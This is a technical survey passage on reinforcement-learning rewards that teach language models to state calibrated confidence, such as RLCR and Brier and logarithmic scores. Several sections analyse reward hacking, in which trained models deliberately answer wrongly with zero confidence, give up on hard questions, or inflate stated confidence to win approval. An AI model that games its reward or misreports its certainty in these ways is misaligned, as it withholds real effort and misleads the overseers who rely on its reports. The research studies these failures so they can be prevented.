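The models trained on Big-Math show a smaller advantage for RLCR. Here the columns marked "other tests" average five tests on different subjects, and the rest average three maths tests:

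| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy, other tests | AUROC | AUROC, other tests | Brier | Brier, other tests | ECE | ECE, other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness reward only | 72.9% | 52.5% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| The same, with a classifier (log loss) | 72.9% | 52.5% | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| The same, with a classifier (Brier loss) | 72.9% | 52.5% | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
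| RLCR | 72.7% | 50.9% | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| RLCR after a supervised warm-up | 72.2% | 43.8% | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Each classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the question and the response and predicts whether the answer is right. On maths, the classifiers matched RLCR's ECE and were clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar subjects, the classifier with the Brier loss came close to RLCR. The claim in the paper's abstract that RLCR outperforms classifiers is true of the HotpotQA averages but not of maths without the warm-up. RLCR does have a practical advantage, because using a classifier requires training and running two large models.

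The warm-up was meant to improve the written analysis, which remained generic after ordinary RLCR training on maths. One problem was to work out how many different films five friends had watched, given that they saw some of them together. The RLCR model failed to subtract some of the shared films and answered 71 instead of 63. Its analysis did not identify this mistake but cited possible ambiguity in the wording, and it gave a confidence of 0.6.

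For the warm-up, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, write an analysis of each of the base model's solutions to 500 problems. Qwen learned to imitate these analyses before starting RLCR. This version had the best calibration in the table, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%.

When the researchers read the model's responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer section. The low accuracy had at first suggested that the model had forgotten what it knew. The researchers added a warning to the prompt not to put arbitrary numbers in the answer section when the question had nothing to do with maths, and this raised accuracy to 49.8%. ECE rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21.

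Damani and colleagues still claim in the abstract on the ICLR site that RLCR improves calibration "with no loss in accuracy". Their experiments mostly support this for RLCR without the warm-up, though accuracy fell by 1.6 points on unfamiliar subjects after maths training. Ma and colleagues, among others, later reported a loss in accuracy.

### Other ways to reward doubt

Damani and colleagues also took the model already trained for correctness and continued training it with only a Brier reward on the whole response. Accuracy fell to zero as the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which earned it a perfect Brier score.

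When the update covered only the analysis and confidence, as in Rewarding Doubt, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, so the confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suspect that the correctness-trained model was a poor starting point because its outputs had become less varied. They also suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may help each other. The two explanations can't be separated with this experiment.

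Another model earned 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Its accuracy was 62.1% when it had to answer, but its ECE was 0.31. Partial credit for declining teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above a single threshold, here 50%. The model may also stop attempting hard questions and so lose the chance to get better at them.

### What the written analysis adds

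RLCR changes both the reward and the prompt, which asks the model to write about its doubts. To separate the two effects, Damani and colleagues tested both trained models with and without the analysis:

| Model and prompt | Tokens per response, HotpotQA | Accuracy | Brier | ECE | ECE, other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness reward, no analysis | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
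| Correctness reward, with analysis | 224 | 62.3% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR, no analysis | 113 | 61.7% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR, with analysis | 249 | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward improved calibration far more than the uncertainty analysis did. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty reduced ECE by only 0.03 on HotpotQA, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. Leaving out the analysis cuts the number of tokens by more than half and keeps most of the improvement in calibration.

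Without the analysis, however, the RLCR model's Brier score of 0.23 was about what it would have scored by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The analysis may therefore account for much of the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The experiment doesn't show how a model trained without writing an analysis would perform, because the same RLCR model produced both rows.

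The researchers also trained classifiers to predict correctness from each model's responses, after removing RLCR's stated confidence. Small classifiers did better with the RLCR responses, which included an analysis. Classifiers with 7 billion parameters did about equally well with either model's responses. The analysis seems to contain useful information, but a large enough model can work it out from the solution alone.

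### Using confidence to weight votes

A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several answers to a question and choose the most frequent one. With stated confidence, each answer can count in proportion to how sure the model was. In the notation of Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, the chosen answer is the one with the largest total

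Σᵢ qᵢ · 1{aᵢ = a},

where aᵢ is the i-th sampled answer and qᵢ is its stated confidence. Suppose three responses answer 71 with a confidence of 0.3 each, and two answer 63 with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7. An ordinary vote chooses 71 by three to two, but the weighted vote chooses 63 by 1.5 to 0.9.

Damani and colleagues tested confidence-weighted voting with the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA. Averaged over seven datasets, it was more accurate than an ordinary vote, picking the single response with the highest confidence, or weighting votes by how likely the model was to generate each response. The method needs no further training or separate reward model.

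Weighted voting also works with models that have had no Brier training. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) tested it on nine models and four datasets in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. They illustrate how it can save computation with a model that chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time. An ordinary vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, but fewer than 10 are enough if right answers get twice the weight of wrong ones.

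In the experiments, the most useful measure of confidence was the probability that the model gave to "1" when asked to rate its answer as 0 or 1. With votes weighted by this probability, ten samples matched the accuracy of an ordinary vote over 18.6 samples. When the models instead stated a confidence from 0 to 100, ten weighted samples matched an ordinary vote over 14.4.

The best-calibrated measure was the least useful for voting. It used the 0 or 1 that the model wrote, and its ECE was 0.005 after a standard rescaling, but a vote weighted by it with ten samples only matched an unweighted vote with 11.1. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If it states 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one, it is perfectly calibrated. But all answers to the same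 question then get equal weight, so the result is the same as in an unweighted vote.

A weighted vote depends on telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues test this by pairing a right and a wrong answer to the same question and counting how often the right one has the higher confidence. The share was 62.3% for the confidence measure that helped voting most and 52.2% for the one that helped least. Ordinary AUROC doesn't isolate this ability, because it also compares answers to different questions.

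The Brier reward encourages this ability because every response gets its own correctness label. The voting results suggest that the RLCR model learned at least some of it, since the vote would not have changed if confidence had depended only on the question.

Damani and colleagues also tried sampling several analyses of the same answer and averaging the confidences. This improved the Brier score only modestly, because the model usually stated a similar confidence each time.

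### Rival answers can add up to more than 1

A model can report similar confidence each time it gives the same answer, yet its confidences in different answers can contradict each other. Suppose a model answers the same question repeatedly, and its confidence averages 0.6 when it answers "French", 0.5 when it answers "Italian" and 0.3 when it answers "American". At most one of these answers can be right, so the averages should add up to no more than 1, but they add up to 1.4.

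Damani and colleagues calculated these totals for their models. RLCR's totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they were often higher, but still much closer to 1 than the correctness-trained model's.

The reward doesn't measure this directly, since it scores each response separately. The model also states its confidence after reasoning its way to one answer, which may make that answer look more plausible than the alternatives. Having the model list several answers together, with a probability for each, might help.

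The researchers name these contradictions as one of RLCR's main remaining weaknesses, along with its high calibration error on unfamiliar tasks. They suggest training for longer and on more varied data.

### Why some models stay too confident

RLCR's results depend heavily on the model and the training setup. Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models:

| Model | ECE, correctness reward only | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, correctness reward only | AUROC, RLCR |
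| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Qwen3-8B remained noticeably overconfident on the kind of question it had trained on. It did better on unfamiliar datasets, where RLCR reduced ECE from 0.29 to 0.17 and raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.71.

Other researchers have had similar trouble. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on maths, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise, and the model kept giving the same few high confidence values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on one maths test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that RLCR's confidence values on Big-Math were mostly high, with hardly any very low ones.

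*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports an attempt with Qwen3-14B that failed almost completely. Over 437 training steps on trivia questions with a similar reward, the model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so this shows only that RLCR doesn't work automatically.

Wang and colleagues explain the problem by how often the model tries each number. Treat the possible confidence values as a menu, where the model picks value i with probability πᵢ and earns an average reward of uᵢ for it. If J is the average reward over the whole menu, the update changes the model's preference for value i in proportion to

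πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

A confidence value the model rarely states therefore gets only a small push, however good it is. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 98% of its responses and 0.3 in the other 2%. The push towards 0.3 is about 13 times weaker than if the model stated both values equally often. In about half of all groups of 32 responses, 0.3 wouldn't appear at all.

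Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before RLCR. They sample 50 responses to each question and set the target confidence for each response halfway between the question's success rate and the response's label (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for every target, so the model trains on the full range of confidence levels. It is trained on the target confidence for every response, but on the reasoning only in right responses. Across 16 tests, CalibSFT improved calibration and AUROC for RLCR and four other methods, with similar accuracy.

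Pavlenko and colleagues got much better results from RLCR without such a stage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,000 maths problems:

| Test | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 75.0% | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | 88.9% | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AIME 2023–25 | 9.4% | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In Damani and colleagues' maths experiment, the same base model had an AUROC of only 0.67 on MATH-500. Both groups removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that can't explain the difference. Pavlenko and colleagues used different problems, adjusted the training to keep the model's outputs varied, and included an example answer with a confidence of 0.25 in their prompt. The last two choices would make the model more likely to try low confidence values early, which fits Wang and colleagues' explanation.

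*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) describes a different failure. Its RLCR model, which stated its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, tended to use only 1 or 10. The paper attributes this to the Brier score, but that can't be the whole explanation, because stating the honest probability gives a better expected Brier score than stating either extreme. The training algorithm is a more likely cause, especially if it kept the division that drove forecasts to the extremes in earlier experiments.

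## Which combined rewards can be gamed, 2026

RLCR subtracts the Brier score once from the correctness reward. A developer who wanted better calibration might subtract it twice, or use the logarithmic score instead because it penalizes false certainty more heavily. With either change, the model can get a higher reward for deliberately answering wrongly with low stated confidence than for making an honest attempt, which the correctness reward was meant to prevent. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and in July 2026 they worked out which combinations prevent it.

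### How much weight the Brier score can have

Let the Brier score have a weight of k, so that the reward is

R = z − k(q − z)²,

where z is the correctness label and q the stated confidence. The weight only scales the penalty, so the best confidence to state is still p, the answer's chance of being right. An honest attempt then earns on average

p − kp(1 − p).

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so trying is worthwhile only if its expected reward, p − kp(1 − p), is positive. This requires the chance of success, p, to be above 1 − 1/k. For k = 1, trying is better than giving up whenever there is some chance of success. For k = 2, the chance must be above 50%, and for k = 4, above 75%.

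| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, k = 1 | Honest attempt, k = 2 | Deliberate error, confidence 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |

The weight k on the Brier term must not exceed 1, and RLCR sets it to 1, the largest safe value. This limit scales with the reward for a right answer. If a length penalty cut that reward from 1 to 0.7 but didn't change the reward for wrong answers, the limit on k would also fall to 0.7.

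A smaller weight rewards the model more for improving on hard questions. With k = 0.5, raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.065 to the expected reward, compared with 0.03 under RLCR. But it also halves the penalty for every error in the stated confidence.

Calibration measures can't detect this kind of gaming, because a model that writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated. Tan and colleagues add that a model may give up on only some questions. If it improves on the others, overall accuracy can rise during training and hide the problem.

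### Why the logarithmic score is harder to combine

With the logarithmic score, a right answer earns 1 + k ln q and a wrong one earns k ln(1 − q). For k = 1, an honest attempt earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative for any chance below about 0.648. A model with a 60% chance of being right would expect −0.07 from trying and 0 from giving up.

Lowering the weight k reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. However small k is, the reward for a right answer, 1 + k ln q, falls without limit as the confidence q approaches 0. A deliberately wrong answer therefore always earns a higher reward than an honest attempt if the question is hard enough.

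The remedy is to combine a small weight, k, with a minimum confidence that the model can state. If the minimum is 1/203, or about 0.5%, a right answer at that confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one when k is no more than 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. A minimum confidence isn't enough by itself, because at full weight it would have to be about 27%, and the model couldn't express serious doubt.

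### Three conditions and one theorem

Tan and colleagues' general result covers any pair of rewards that depend on the stated confidence, f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one. They ask for three properties:

- Interpretability: f rises with the stated confidence, and g falls.
- Proper scoring: for any chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p.
- Best effort: the expected reward for an honest report rises with p, so a better answer always pays more.

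Interpretability follows from proper scoring, so only two conditions are needed. Damani and colleagues used the same two in their proof for RLCR, but assumed that the extra reward for being right was constant.

The theorem reduces the conditions to a short check. A reward can't be gamed if and only if there is a function s(q), never negative, such that

f′(q) = (1 − q)s(q) and g′(q) = −q s(q),

and f is at least as large as g at the lowest confidence. (The paper uses h = −s. If s is positive everywhere, the honest report is the only best one.)

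The two equations guarantee honesty. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward changes with the stated confidence at the rate

p f′(q) + (1 − p) g′(q) = (p − q)s(q),

so it rises until q reaches p and falls afterwards.

The last part of the check ensures that an honest model can't raise its expected reward by being right less often. An honest report earns G(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p) on average, and the slope of G is f(p) − g(p), because the other terms cancel. Since f rises and g falls, this gap is smallest at the lowest confidence. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there, it does so at every confidence level.

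Every proper scoring rule has a convex function G(p), which is the expected reward for a model that honestly reports its chance of success p. For the Brier score alone, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. A model with p below 0.5 can therefore raise its expected reward by getting worse. It can lower p to any value by writing gibberish some of the time, and still report that value honestly. Adding the correctness reward changes G(p) to p², which increases from p = 0 to p = 1, so lowering p no longer raises the reward.

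With k = 2, the expected reward is 2p² − p, where p is the model's chance of being right. It falls until p = 0.25, then rises and reaches 0 again at p = 0.5. Tan and colleagues describe this reward as safe above 0.25, which is true only for small changes in effort. A model with a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.08. Slipping to 30% would lower that to −0.12, but giving up completely would raise it to 0.

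The same gap affects their recipe for rewards that make a model give up on purpose below a chosen threshold t, for uses where a poor guess does harm. The recipe subtracts f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. With RLCR, this gives an expected reward of (p − t)² for an honest attempt and t² for a deliberate error with a confidence of 0, so the model does better by giving up whenever p is below 2t, instead of the intended t. If the grader can recognise a refusal, it is simpler to leave RLCR as it is and give a reward of t² for "I don't know". An honest attempt then has an expected reward of p², so declining is better exactly when p is below t.

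The conditions also apply to rewards that look nothing like a Brier score. *Scaling with Confidence* proposes C3RL, a reward that uses a confidence scale from 1 to 10. It adds 0.1 for a right answer stated above 5 or a wrong answer stated at 5 or below, and subtracts 0.1 in the other two cases. A right answer earns much more than a wrong one at every confidence, so a model can't gain by answering wrong on purpose. But a 6 earns the same as a 10, so the reward trains the model only to report whether its chance of being right is above one half. In the paper's results, C3RL produces a smoother spread of confidence values than RLCR, although the reward gives no incentive for this.

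### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained three small models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B) on up to four datasets. Big-Math and the harder DeepMath-103K contain maths problems. The other two are HotpotQA and HotpotQA-Modified, which removes two paragraphs from each question. On easy questions both removed paragraphs are irrelevant, on medium ones the model loses one of the two paragraphs it needs, and on hard ones it loses both.

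The model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which the program rescaled to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Training used eight responses per question and left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Only Qwen2.5-3B was trained on all four datasets. These are some of its accuracies:

| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
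| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic, k = 1 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic, k = 0.19 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
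| RLCR (k = 1) | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

Without a correctness reward, the model almost entirely stopped answering. With a Brier weight of 2, accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model was choosing which questions to get wrong. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic score did more damage at full weight, in line with its higher threshold, but almost none at a weight of 0.19. Tan and colleagues report that the other two models largely behaved as the theory predicts.

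The theory explains less well why the damage varied so much between datasets, and Tan and colleagues leave that question open. With k = 2, accuracy on DeepMath collapsed at every level of difficulty, including on easy problems that the correctness-trained model solved 53% of the time. On Big-Math almost nothing changed, even though accuracy on the hard problems was far below the 50% threshold.

A rough calculation suggests why the collapse varied by dataset. It assumes that the model can tell only which of the three difficulty levels a question belongs to, and that it is as accurate as the correctness-trained model. With k = 2, honest effort would score an average of −0.04 on DeepMath, −0.01 on HotpotQA-Modified, 0.21 on ordinary HotpotQA and 0.38 on Big-Math, while giving up on every question scores 0. The collapse was total on DeepMath, partial on HotpotQA-Modified and absent on the other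 two. The same calculation for the logarithmic score puts the four datasets in nearly the same order and also fits the results. Training may therefore teach a general habit of trying or giving up before it teaches the model to choose question by question. Choosing would be easier on HotpotQA-Modified, where missing evidence is easy to notice.

Earlier evidence of collapse was thinner. Damani and colleagues' model had collapsed under a Brier reward alone, but they found no clear case of gaming when a model learned correctness and calibration together. *Scaling with Confidence* provides a second test of a Brier reward without a correctness term, using SaySelf's formula. These are its results on questions like those used in training:

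| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, Brier only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, Brier only | ECE, RLCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.3% | 66.6% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 0.075 | 0.109 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.2% | 45.9% | 13.1% | 43.3% | 0.060 | 0.072 |

With the Brier reward alone, Llama lost about two thirds of its accuracy, while Qwen still improved by ten points. A plausible reason is that the curve −p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right, is lowest at one half. A small improvement in p therefore raises the reward if p is already above one half and lowers it if p is below, and Qwen started with more questions above one half. Qwen might also have collapsed with longer training, since these runs lasted about 100 steps, compared with 500 in Tan and colleagues' main experiments.

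In both cases, the Brier reward alone gave a lower ECE than RLCR, so someone comparing only calibration would have picked the Llama model that answers 13% of questions correctly.

*Scaling with Confidence* also attributes Llama's small loss of accuracy under RLCR to deliberate errors. RLCR doesn't reward such errors, so the loss probably has another cause.

### Rewards that lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence

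Many rewards satisfy the theorem, but they differ in how much they penalize a model for misjudging its chance of being right. Tan and colleagues arrange them along a range. The correctness reward, which ignores the stated confidence, is at one end. RLCR is in the middle and penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. The Brier-log hybrid is at the other end. It gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Two families of rewards, "Overconfidence-k" and "Underconfidence-k", fill the gaps, with k setting how far a reward is from RLCR.

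The position depends on the function s(q). Reporting q when the truth is p costs the integral of s(x)(x − p) from p to q. RLCR has a constant s of 2, so the cost is (q − p)² in either direction. For the hybrid, s(q) = 1/(1 − q), which grows towards certainty and makes exaggeration more expensive than modesty. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average costs are:

| Reward | Stating 0.9 | Stating 0.5 |
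| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Apart from the correctness reward, all of these rewards make 0.7 the best report, so a perfectly trained model would report 0.7 under each of them. The differences between them matter when the model can't estimate its chance of being correct exactly or when training stops early. In the experiments, models trained with rewards at the overconfident end tended to be more overconfident, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format.

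The choice also seems to affect accuracy. Tan and colleagues say that all the safe rewards led to largely similar accuracy to the correctness reward, but the hybrid was clearly worse on DeepMath. It reached 33%, 23% and 29% on easy, medium and hard problems, compared with 53%, 39% and 42% for the correctness reward.

The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares honest reports, and most models start out overconfident. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.95 for every answer. To earn more than a deliberate error with a confidence of 0, it needs to be right 47.5% of the time under RLCR and 68% under the hybrid. If its accuracy is below the threshold, it would earn the most by keeping its answers and lowering its confidence, but until it learns to do that, it can raise its reward by making deliberate errors. This might explain the hybrid's losses on a dataset where accuracy was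 mostly below 50%.

### Penalising wrong answers at a stated threshold

A different line of work starts from exams that deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues, in the 2026 *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose telling the model a threshold t in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

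p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

A fixed penalty, like partial credit for declining, teaches a model only one threshold for answering. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty therefore produces only one compromise between answering often and answering correctly.

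Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to teach one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, every threshold. For each maths problem in training, they drew a threshold at random between 0 and 1, put it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. But the model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt. It declined too often when mistakes carried no penalty, and was still overconfident when the threshold was 1.

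Wu and colleagues blame noisy training. Large penalties are probably part of the reason. One question in a hundred has a threshold above 0.99, so its penalty is more than 99 points, and the average penalty over all thresholds is infinite. A few mistakes on such questions can outweigh everything else in a batch.

Their second approach removes the threshold from the prompt. The model always answers and states a confidence q, and a program then applies each threshold t. If q is at least t, the answer counts. If not, the program treats it as "I don't know". The reward is the average score over all thresholds.

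To keep the scores bounded, Wu and colleagues rescale them so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and declining earns 2t − 1. Answering is still worthwhile only above t. If all thresholds are equally important, the answer counts for every t from 0 to q and the program declines for every t from q to 1. The part from declining is

∫ (2t − 1) dt from q to 1 = q − q².

A right answer adds q to this and a wrong one subtracts q, so

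right: q + q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²
wrong: −q + q − q² = −q².

This is exactly the RLCR reward. Stating a confidence under RLCR is therefore the same as taking an exam without knowing the penalty for mistakes, and leaving instructions on when to submit the answer. Honesty is best because stating any other confidence would mean submitting the answer at some thresholds where it loses points on average, or withholding it at some where it would gain them.

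The exam also explains why RLCR's Brier weight is exactly at the limit. If the stated confidence is 0, the program declines at every threshold, so a right answer earns only as much as a wrong one, which is the least the theorem allows.

Tan and colleagues prove the general version. Give each threshold a weight w(t) that is never negative, and use the original penalties without rescaling. Then

f(q) = ∫ w(t) dt and g(q) = −∫ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt,

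with both integrals running from 0 to q. Every reward built this way is safe. Conversely, every safe reward has this form, apart from a constant added to f and another added to g, where the constant for right answers must be at least as large as the one for wrong answers. As with the farmers and their frost forecasts, choosing a reward amounts to deciding which thresholds matter most.

Treating all thresholds as equally important does not determine a single reward, because the result also depends on how the penalties are scaled. With the original penalties, equal weights give f(q) = q and g(q) = q + ln(1 − q), which is the Brier-log hybrid. RLCR requires the weight 2(1 − t), which offsets the larger penalties at high thresholds by counting those thresholds less.

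Wu and colleagues also tried weighting each threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which emphasises thresholds near 0 and 1, and leaving out the extremes. This gives a clipped logarithmic score. With thresholds from 1/203 to 202/203, the reward is the same, apart from a constant, as the one Tan and colleagues found safe at a weight of 0.19. The averaging sets that weight automatically, which Wu and colleagues present as an advantage over tuning it by hand.

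They measured success by the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and by how much this ratio improves when the model declines to answer based on its stated confidence. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard maths problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for their best 4-billion-parameter model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, declining multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. The measure compares each model with itself, so it doesn't show that the small model made fewer mistakes than GPT-5. On SimpleQA, whose factual questions are very different from the training problems, the small model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

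### Main rewards that pay for confidence

Many developers also train models on ratings from people, or from a reward model that imitates them, and raters may prefer answers that sound sure. If this preference adds a bonus of aq to the Brier reward for a stated confidence of q, a model whose chance of being right is p maximizes its expected reward by reporting p + a/2 instead of p. With a = 0.2, the model does best by overstating probabilities up to 0.9 by 0.1 and claiming certainty above that.

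The bonus biases the stated confidence but doesn't give the model a reason to answer wrongly. When the bonus is added to RLCR, the best report has an expected reward of (p + a/2)² as long as p + a/2 is below 1, and this reward still rises with p. A larger Brier weight k would reduce the bias to a/(2k), but the limit on k allows little increase unless the developer also raises the reward for right answers.

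A constant shift does limited harm, because anyone who knows a can correct it by subtracting a/2 from the stated confidence. This correction fails at the top of the scale, where answers with a 91% and a 99% chance of being right both get a confidence of 1.

Approval that depends on a cut-off is worse. Suppose raters, or a company's rules, accept an answer only if the stated confidence is at least 0.8, and acceptance adds 0.04 to the reward. If an answer's chance of being correct is p, raising the stated confidence from p to 0.8 lowers the expected Brier reward by (0.8 − p)², which is less than 0.04 when p is between 0.6 and 0.8. The model therefore states 0.8 for every answer in that range, and readers can no longer tell which of them are more likely to be correct.

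*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that the overseer creates the conflict between rewarding accurate reports and using them to approve actions. In its model, an AI system reports its chance of success, a proper scoring rule rewards it for accuracy, and the same report decides whether it may act. An overseer who wants to approve only the actions worth taking needs a rule that separates them sharply from the rest. A bonus that rises in a straight line with the reported chance can't do this, and any other bonus distorts the reports in a way that a fixed correction can't undo. The paper proves that whenever perfect selection is possible, the overseer's best approval rule is never a straight line.

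The overseer can still make good decisions by allowing for the exaggeration. In the example, a company that wants to accept every answer with at least a 60% chance of being right should set the cut-off at 0.8, because the model gains by claiming 0.8 only if its real estimate is at least 0.6. Approval doesn't have to jump at the cut-off, as long as it rises steeply enough. A rise in the chance of approval from 0 to 1 between 0.7 and 0.8 would be enough here.

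This works only if the value of approval is small compared with the expected score lost by misreporting. If it were above 0.16 in the example, a model with slightly less than a 60% chance would gain by claiming certainty, and no cut-off could exclude that model. The overseer must also know the value of approval, which is a reasonable assumption for a bonus written into the training code but much less so for a preference hidden in a reward model.

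Leng and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models tended to give higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, whatever the quality of the response.

The effect on a trained model is less clear. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the question and −1 for contradicting it. Language that sounded certain earned up to 0.5 more. After 750 steps, ECE on 1,000 multiple-choice questions had risen only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38) and is too small to call a collapse.

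Sahoo suggests that the model resisted the training, since it had corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts before training. The test may also have missed the effect, because it measured the probabilities the model gave to options A to D, while the reward acted on the wording of its answers. A model could learn to sound certain without changing those probabilities.

Sahoo's reward contained no Brier term, so Sahoo's work did not test the predicted shift of a/2. A developer can keep the stated confidence from affecting approval by removing it before raters or a reward model see the response. The model could still gain approval by using wording that sounds more confident than the number it states.

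## Whether the calibration term costs accuracy, 2026

RLCR's reward is highest when a model gives its most likely answer with calibrated confidence, but training can end far from that optimum. In the failed attempt with Qwen3-14B, average stated confidence barely changed. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports that supervised training from the same checkpoint reached an ECE of 0.031, so the model could learn to state calibrated confidence, but reinforcement learning didn't teach it to.

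Training can improve a model's calibration while making its answers less accurate. Ma and colleagues reported such a loss of accuracy at ICML in 2026 and argued that it comes from a basic conflict between accuracy and calibration.

### The reported loss

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its long "thinking" mode switched off, on about 40,000 maths problems. They trained it separately on programming tasks. The last three tests below are programming tests:

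| Test | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% | 0.105 | 0.051 |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0% | 75.0% | 0.277 | 0.143 |
| AMC 2024 | 58.9% | 60.5% | 0.370 | 0.132 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% | 0.515 | 0.224 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 24.1% | 0.593 | 0.134 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 32.0% | 26.7% | 0.393 | 0.231 |
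| LiveCodeBench v6 | 27.8% | 24.8% | 0.386 | 0.290 |
| HumanEval+ | 94.4% | 93.1% | 0.083 | 0.036 |

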